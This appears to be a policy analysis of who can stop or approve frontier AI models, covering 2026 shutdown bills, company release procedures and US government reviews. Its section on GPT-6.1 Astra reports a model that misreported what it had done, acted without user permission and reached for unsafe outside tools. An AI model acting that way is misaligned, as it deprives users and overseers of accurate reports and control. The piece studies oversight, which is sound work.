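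Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any incident, and it would cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk would also have to come from particular causes, such as help with making weapons or escape from human control.

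The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting at most 45 days. The company would normally receive a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

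A company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, but at a hearing run by the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses. A judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds.

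California's proposal would give courts an earlier role. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration released it on 18 November 2026, after a four-person expert panel advised on it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. CalMatters adds that the power is for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system, so the company would have the first chance to act.

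| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop? | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| What justifies it? | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| When can a court intervene? | As soon as the company petitions, within 60 days | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | As soon as the developer challenges the order |
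| When does the order end? | No fixed date | After 45 days if provisional; after 90 if final, unless renewed | When the imminent danger has passed |

Other drafts would require a judge's agreement before the government could halt a model. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which an attorney general could ask a court to block a model's deployment. Their later FRONTIER Act dropped the court step for emergencies. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

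Anthropic would be subject to such orders, so it has an interest in making them harder to issue. Its proposal still deserves consideration, because a federal judge has life tenure and the president can't dismiss her. Federal judges can also issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases. But a judge with only a few hours to read a technical file may have to trust the department that wrote it.

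### Where the bills stand

None of these powers was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The reported changes would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. They do not concern who can issue an emergency order.

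On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. The announcement does not name the official who would hold the power or mention a requirement for anyone else's consent.

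Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader bill, which was also in committee. It would let a new Department of Artificial Intelligence order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Any federal bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but AP expects them to have difficulty passing legislation, partly because President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a presidential veto without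 Republican votes.

California's recommendations also need legislation. State lawmakers could start introducing bills on 7 December. CalMatters quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### When a later check can replace a second consent

If a second check takes two days, the government can leave the model running meanwhile or stop it first and check afterwards. The check takes equally long either way, so the better choice depends on whether more harm comes from leaving dangerous models running or from stopping harmless ones.

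In the example, a lone official stops 8 dangerous models and 4.5 harmless ones. Stopping first is better if an hour of running a dangerous model does more than about 0.56 times as much harm as an hour without a harmless one. If only one of the 100 models were dangerous, the official would stop 0.8 dangerous models and about 5 harmless ones, and the ratio would have to exceed about 6.2. A careful threshold for issuing an order therefore matters even when someone will review the order later.

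This calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily, which it often won't. A cyberattack may do most of its damage in the first few hours, which strengthens the case for stopping first. Customers may put up with a day without a model but move to a competitor after a month, so the review has to come soon. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company might have to wait 45 days before it could bring an ordinary court challenge. A small developer might lose its business by then, even if it eventually won.

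The later reviewer also has to be a different person. The FRONTIER Act would let the same Secretary issue the provisional order, decide the company's challenge, make the final finding and renew the order. A Secretary who misunderstood a test result in June could make the same mistake in September. Requiring new findings makes the official look at the evidence again and makes it harder to leave an order in place through neglect, but it doesn't add another person's judgment. Judicial review does, although a judge who asks only whether an order is arbitrary will let many mistaken orders stand.

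An order can also expire while it is still justified. As written, the FRONTIER Act allows a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and forbids another provisional order on the same facts. If a company requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only about five days would remain to issue the final order. A Secretary who missed that deadline could not stop the model again until the facts changed materially. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a judge briefly extend an order when the department needs more time.

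The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness, since an order with no end date stays in force even if everyone forgets about it. A company with enough money can challenge the order in court, but customers who depend on the model may have no right to do so.

Later review works only if someone can undo the order's effects. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the model's weights, so it could switch the model back on if the Secretary or a court reversed the order. An order to destroy the weights would need a second consent beforehand, because no judge could restore them. The company could disconnect the model first, which would usually remove the urgency and leave time to get that consent.

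Reviewing emergency orders does not help when the official fails to issue one. Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Secretary of Commerce. A licensed verifier would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decline to act. Requiring someone else to sign the order too would make inaction more likely. A better safeguard would be to let a second official, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security, independently stop a model for a few days while a judge decides whether the order should continue.

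## Who must agree inside an AI company before a model is released

Unless a law or an official order prevents it, an AI company decides for itself whether to release a model. Most large developers have published procedures for that decision. As with statutes, readers can learn more about a body's power from what happens when it refuses or does not respond than from a name such as "safety board".

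### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test each model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause harm, how well the protections work, and what risk remains. A head of preparedness leads the technical side of this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

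The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

The group therefore advises but has no veto. Under the framework, it can't "filibuster" either, because the chief executive may decide without its participation. He or his designee also chooses its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. The same person appoints members for one-year terms, so a member who gives unwelcome advice may not be reappointed.

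The Safety and Security Committee is better protected. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Peters reported in 2024, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, that the committee could delay launches over safety concerns. Its members then were Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained stronger guarantees for the committee. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. The terms let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission,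 not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them.

Kolter was to sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he could attend the company's board meetings. When the new structure took effect, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board, so the two boards were hardly independent of each other, even though they were legally separate.

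The committee has a veto by objection. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require the committee to approve every release. If the committee examined one in four bad releases and stopped 80% of those, it would stop only 20% of all bad releases. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

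A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI's own people determine which risks are acceptable. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment.

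The chief executive also has the final say over changes to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. But by August 2026, the rewrite was still in progress and OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra system might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A reviewer has less power if the person she is checking can change the standard she applies, though there may be good reasons to change a rule written before anyone had seen such a model.

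OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by employees, and another to reach customers. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. A firmer rule would specify which conclusions must go to these bodies, and when.

### Anthropic

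The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that depend on it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making it.

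On a natural reading, the chief executive and the officer must both approve, which would give the officer a veto. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them and doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in 2024. A founder can probably refuse a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can, but Kaplan also has a large stake in the company's success.

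Their approval can cover many models at once, because Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for each release. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Employees may therefore be using the model before outsiders can read about those risks. The next Risk Report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

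The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors, and the chief executive can't dismiss them. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some critics therefore doubt that the trust would restrain the company in a serious conflict.

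The board and the trust each hold a veto over some decisions that rely on what the policy calls marginal risk analysis. In this analysis, Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own impose a high risk across the industry, but argues that its models add little to it because competitors' models are dangerous too. If this reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version by the research organisation GovAI, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision based partly on such reasoning.

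The difference matters because someone has to judge whether the role was major. The policy assigns judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people whose decision would need approval. The officer can therefore decide that approval isn't needed. A trustee who sees the report afterwards could object, but the model might already be in use.

OpenAI allows similar reasoning but gives no one an additional veto. It may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, as long as the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These limits are useful, but the chief executive can decide that OpenAI has met them.

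Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. An April revision let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can therefore get another opinion when it would otherwise depend on the company's account.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 does not by itself change who must approve a release, because the policy sets these approvals and the board must agree to any amendment. But the listing may make it more expensive to withhold a model. If investors expect the model, the share price can fall the same day, reducing the wealth of executives and employees who own shares. The trustees have no such stake, but under the ordinary procedure they learn of the decision after the executives have made it.

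### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a stronger internal rule than OpenAI's. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, staff must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable. The model can't go on general release until an appropriate corporate governance body finds the case adequate, so it stays unreleased if that body doesn't answer. This version also extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

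However, the rule does not assign the decision to one permanent, independent body. An earlier version of the framework gave examples of bodies that could decide, including an AGI Safety Council within Google DeepMind, but all of them were internal. Their members may know the technology well but work for the people who want the release.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, left release decisions to a leadership team. Researchers and product staff assessed the remaining risk, with help from other reviewers as needed. The leaders could then ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta promised not to release a model it judged high-risk, but the leaders decided whether a model was high-risk.

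Meta's board is also less able than most to overrule its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

Meta has moved away from requiring a reviewer's approval for changes to its apps. NPR reported in 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes. Teams had previously needed human reviewers' approval before launch, but under the plan they would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complicated ones. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, as long as the teams recognise which changes are complicated.

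### The joint board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve the release of their most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India, before the model's public release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval for the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed to the newspaper that it had run the test without approval. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting.

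The joint board had a formal veto, but Microsoft could release the model to users without the board's approval. A nuclear missile operator cannot as easily launch without the second key. A company could build a similar barrier with a system that is outside the applicant's control and blocks customer access to a new model until the second approver has recorded an approval.

A veto is also weak if the person seeking approval can declare that approval is unnecessary. According to Hagey, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the joint board. When she asked OpenAI's top lawyer, he said he had not given that advice. The account depends on people involved in a bitter dispute, but it suggests a gap that a written rule could close by letting the board decide which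 models it reviews.

OpenAI's directors used a more drastic power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. This suggests that a board needs some power short of dismissal. It doesn't show that a veto over individual releases would fail, because the dispute was not about a single release. Refusing one model would also threaten employees' jobs and shares much less than removing Altman did.

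### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release within weeks. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it also behaved deceptively more often, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which describes a Wall Street Journal interview. The model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

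Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes these findings to OpenAI's safety team. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said developers have to balance persistence against staying within limits. A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to cross a boundary. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" but fell short on safety.

The public accounts do not establish who at OpenAI made the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, and the other reports also attribute the decision to the company. If the published Preparedness Framework still applied, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Jain's team supplied the evidence and she explained the result, but that does not mean she could have stopped the release over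 Altman's objection.

There is also no public evidence that anyone used a veto. Outsiders could not tell whether the Safety and Security Committee objected privately, the executives expected it to object, or the executives read the test results and immediately agreed with the safety team.

The decision does count in OpenAI's favour, because it came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But OpenAI could delay more easily than a company with nothing else to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and a spokesperson promised others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The case shows that OpenAI's procedure can stop a release when its leaders accept the evidence. The veto would be tested only if the committee opposed a release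 that the chief executive wanted.

A company that withholds a model from the public still has to decide whether employees may use it. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe in both settings, but described the bar for shipping to users as "extremely high". An AI agent that exceeds its permissions inside the company could reach code and computer systems that few customers access.

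### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them.

These could reinforce one another. The auditor could check whether staff followed the release procedure and tell the board committee if they had not. Such an auditor might have discovered the missing approval in India. But an auditor who examines the procedure may have no opinion on whether a particular model is safe, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. A committee would hold a veto only if the company's rules or another binding agreement gave it one, as the October 2025 terms did at OpenAI.

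Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators should see more than the finished reports, including how a model behaves in engineers' ordinary work, but working inside the company doesn't by itself give them any say over a release.

Under both companies' published procedures, outside evaluators can review and report but cannot block a release. OpenAI decides when a model warrants independent testing, and its Safety Advisory Group receives outside opinions as part of the evidence. Anthropic's external reviewers get more access. They receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and may publish their disagreements, but not confidential details.

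Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their criticism may appear after the model is released. Anthropic hopes that outside reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust begin their own reviews.

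Embedded evaluators without a veto could still have a large influence if they reported directly to someone who has one. For example, an evaluator at OpenAI who found a concealed test failure could take it to the Safety and Security Committee before the release. If she could speak only to the managers who had concealed it, her access would achieve little. It also matters who can end her placement. An evaluator whose organisation depends on the company for most of its income has a reason to soften her criticism, and Anthropic's policy rules out external reviewers in that position.

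### How the arrangements compare

The test of independence applied to government bodies works here too, with the addition of the power to block and the default outcome.

| Reviewer | Own information | Protection from the chief executive | Can it block a release? | If it does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Staff reports; can ask for more tests and outside opinions | None; he or his designee appoints it | No | The chief executive can proceed |
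| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mostly reports from management | Strong | Yes | The release can proceed |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff reports and internal criticism | None in the policy | Apparently | The Risk Report lacks a required approval |
| Anthropic's board and trust, ordinary cases | The report, after approval; the trust can order an outside review | Strong | Not under the release procedure | The release can proceed |
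| Anthropic's board and trust, when marginal risk is decisive | As above, but before approval | Strong | Yes, either of them | The release must wait |
| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | A safety case from staff | None in the framework | Yes, at critical capability levels | The release must wait |
| Meta's reviewers, 2025 framework | Staff assessments | None in the framework | No | The leadership team can proceed |
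| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company documents, and sometimes their own tests | Depends on their contract | No | The release can proceed |

Nearly everyone in the table relies on evidence from the company's staff, so one misleading report could fool them all. The outside evaluators are most likely to discover the problem, but they can't stop a release. A company could require the committee to hear from the evaluators before it decides.

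Employees provide a further check. Anthropic commits to sharing its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A warning is harder for a company to hide when many people have read it. These employees can raise concerns, but the company does not have to delay the release while someone investigates.

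### One accountable person

OpenAI defends its procedure by saying that it makes roles clear. If the chief executive makes the final decision, everyone knows whom to blame, and advisers cannot block a release by endlessly asking for more evidence. One person can also weigh all the results together, which can produce fewer mistakes than two separate vetoes, as the comparison of approval rules showed.

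A single leader can also quickly restrain a company. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Agreeing on such a pause would have been harder if several executives with different products to protect had each needed to consent.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies may set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research. An inflexible veto could therefore increase the danger to the world even if it made one company safer. Outsiders cannot easily check this argument, and every developer has a reason to believe that it is the careful one. Requiring the board and the trust to approve decisions based on the argument is a reasonable precaution.

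Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, argued in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make profits. The chief executive answers for a bad release, but also receives much of the credit and money from a successful one, while strangers may bear most of the harm. Holding him responsible afterwards won't compensate them for a catastrophe. It also requires someone with the power to do so, and at Meta the chief executive himself holds the most shareholder votes.

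The argument from speed does not rule out a second approval for releases. OpenAI could let its chief executive stop a model alone, as he can now, and still require the Safety and Security Committee's written consent before releasing a model at the Critical level to the public. He would remain responsible for proposing the release, and the committee would be accountable for any refusal, including the refusal of a good model.

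## Who approves AI models and developers in government

No US law requires AI companies to get government permission before releasing a model. Yet in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models to comply with a government order, and OpenAI held back a release because officials asked it to.

### A voluntary review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. The Trump administration soon considered examining such models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of Executive Order 14409 would reportedly have made this review mandatory, and a later draft gave the government 90 days. The final order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, made the review voluntary and limited it to 30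 days.

The review covers only a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether to designate a model as covered. If the director does, the developer can let the government examine the model before other "trusted partners" get access, and the government helps choose those partners. The developer may decline all of this, so the director's decision does not block anything.

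The order required the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to design the review. The Federal Register text lists the Commerce Department only among those they must consult, but Commerce's consent came to matter more than any other department's.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the government has too little time to find the risks. The legal journal Just Security argued that the administration could not have made the review mandatory without a law, new or existing, that gave it the power. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to existing export control law.

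### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic says it had spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms.

Accounts differ on whether anyone in government objected before the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, indicates that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both accounts could be true if different officials were involved. Either way, Anthropic had no procedure for finding out whether the government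 as a whole agreed, and the lack of an objection did not protect it later.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter. Anthropic now needed US permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, probably because it could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at short notice.

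According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account against the government's evidence.

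The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This argument does not depend on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards. It is a reasonable case for a short delay, but officials could have made it before the launch, when a delay would have disrupted far fewer people.

Public accounts mention no other agency whose consent Commerce needed. Anthropic could have asked a court to intervene, and the order raised a real legal question about whether export controls can govern access to a model. The company chose to comply and negotiate. On 26 June, Commerce let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models.

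Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter to Anthropic, he added that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Commerce had first ordered restrictions on a model already in use, but it ended up approving the model's return and obtaining a promise that covered future models too. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because it could not sell its best models in the meantime.

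### Approval of GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government wanted a limited release first and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The plan for a limited release came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to The Decoder, Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies.

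The preview began on 26 June. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, puts the number of customers at about 20. In a public statement milder than Altman's memo, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list of customers only informs the government, but the power to strike out names would give it a veto over each customer. TechCentral quotes Altman as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers", which suggests that the government had such a veto.

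Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July, Axios reported that Commerce had approved a broad launch, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

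OpenAI was formally free to ignore the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products for refusing, or at least failing, to satisfy the same officials.

### One veto or several?

To OpenAI, several parts of the government appeared to hold a veto. Agreement with two White House offices was not enough, and Lutnick's warning implied that other agencies could still object. Requiring several approvals can block many acceptable models. If five agencies must all agree, and each wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable models, together they will block about 23% of them, assuming their errors are independent.

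The president can dismiss the people who run these agencies, so their separate vetoes are close to a single veto under his control. The arrangement can therefore be slow and unpredictable for a company and still give the public little protection against a president who wants to help one developer or punish another.

The agencies can still catch one another's mistakes when the president has no strong view, as long as they do not all rely on the same classified tests. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than Commerce does, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has its own testers.

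### The framework that stayed secret

The administration finished the details of the voluntary review by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose those details, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. They had still not been released on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

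The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinionated account of an Axios report, describes leaked details of the framework. It covers only closed models, which a company keeps on its own or its partners' computers, and exempts models with published weights. During the 30-day review, the government would also limit the company's own employees' use of a new model.

If the leak is accurate, the rule on employees is stricter than most release rules, which don't cover internal use. The exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify, because a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but can't withdraw published weights. The administration may have judged that the most dangerous models were all closed, but the release of one equally dangerous open-weight model would change that.

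Secrecy also favours companies that already deal with the government. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the large companies had read it, while developers of open models were largely left out. Companies that know the criteria can test their models against them months ahead, while others may learn of a problem only when they are ready to launch.

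The government could publish the threshold for a review without publishing the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares this to export controls on encryption, which for decades specified the key lengths that required a licence while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. An equally simple number for AI is hard to find. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, while a test of hacking ability is more closely related to danger but easier for a developer to game.

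### What has changed since October

On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its members come from many agencies, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will submit its findings to Trump and his chief of staff. It is advisory and cannot block a model.

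Clayton's stated priority is incident reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he gave the example of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The task force is considering whether to require reports of such incidents. Mandatory reporting would give officials better evidence for a veto, but it would not give them the power to veto.

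After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies that signed its accord in September would hire external auditors by the end of the year and would aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the full list). None of these steps requires the companies to get the government's consent before releasing a model.

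The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first deploying them and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could generally deploy its model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

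The bill would give the NSA a real veto, but models would be approved by default. This protects companies from a slow agency, but if the NSA is understaffed, the public bears the risk from models released because the agency had no time to review them.

### The dispute over who should decide

Security officials want to see a model early so they can learn which attacks it makes possible and prepare for them. A few weeks of access might let them repair government systems before criminals or foreign armies can use the same model. Developers can also test for dangerous abilities, but they do not know which weaknesses in military networks remain unfixed, and officials cannot tell private testers who lack a security clearance.

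Both companies accept part of this argument. On the day it switched off Fable, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea. OpenAI objected that limited access also keeps a model from people who would use it to defend themselves, and it did not want the arrangement to become permanent.

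In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest case against the government's method. He argued that the export order had made the review voluntary in name only, because every developer now knew what could happen to a company that refused. He conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he worried that one president could decide in secret which models to release and who would get them first. A president could, for example, treat his own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's.

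Anthropic's history with the administration makes this concern harder to dismiss. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was suing over the label. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, since it soon restored the models and also restrained OpenAI, which had no such dispute. But a company that never sees the evidence can't tell whether a refusal was based on security or politics.

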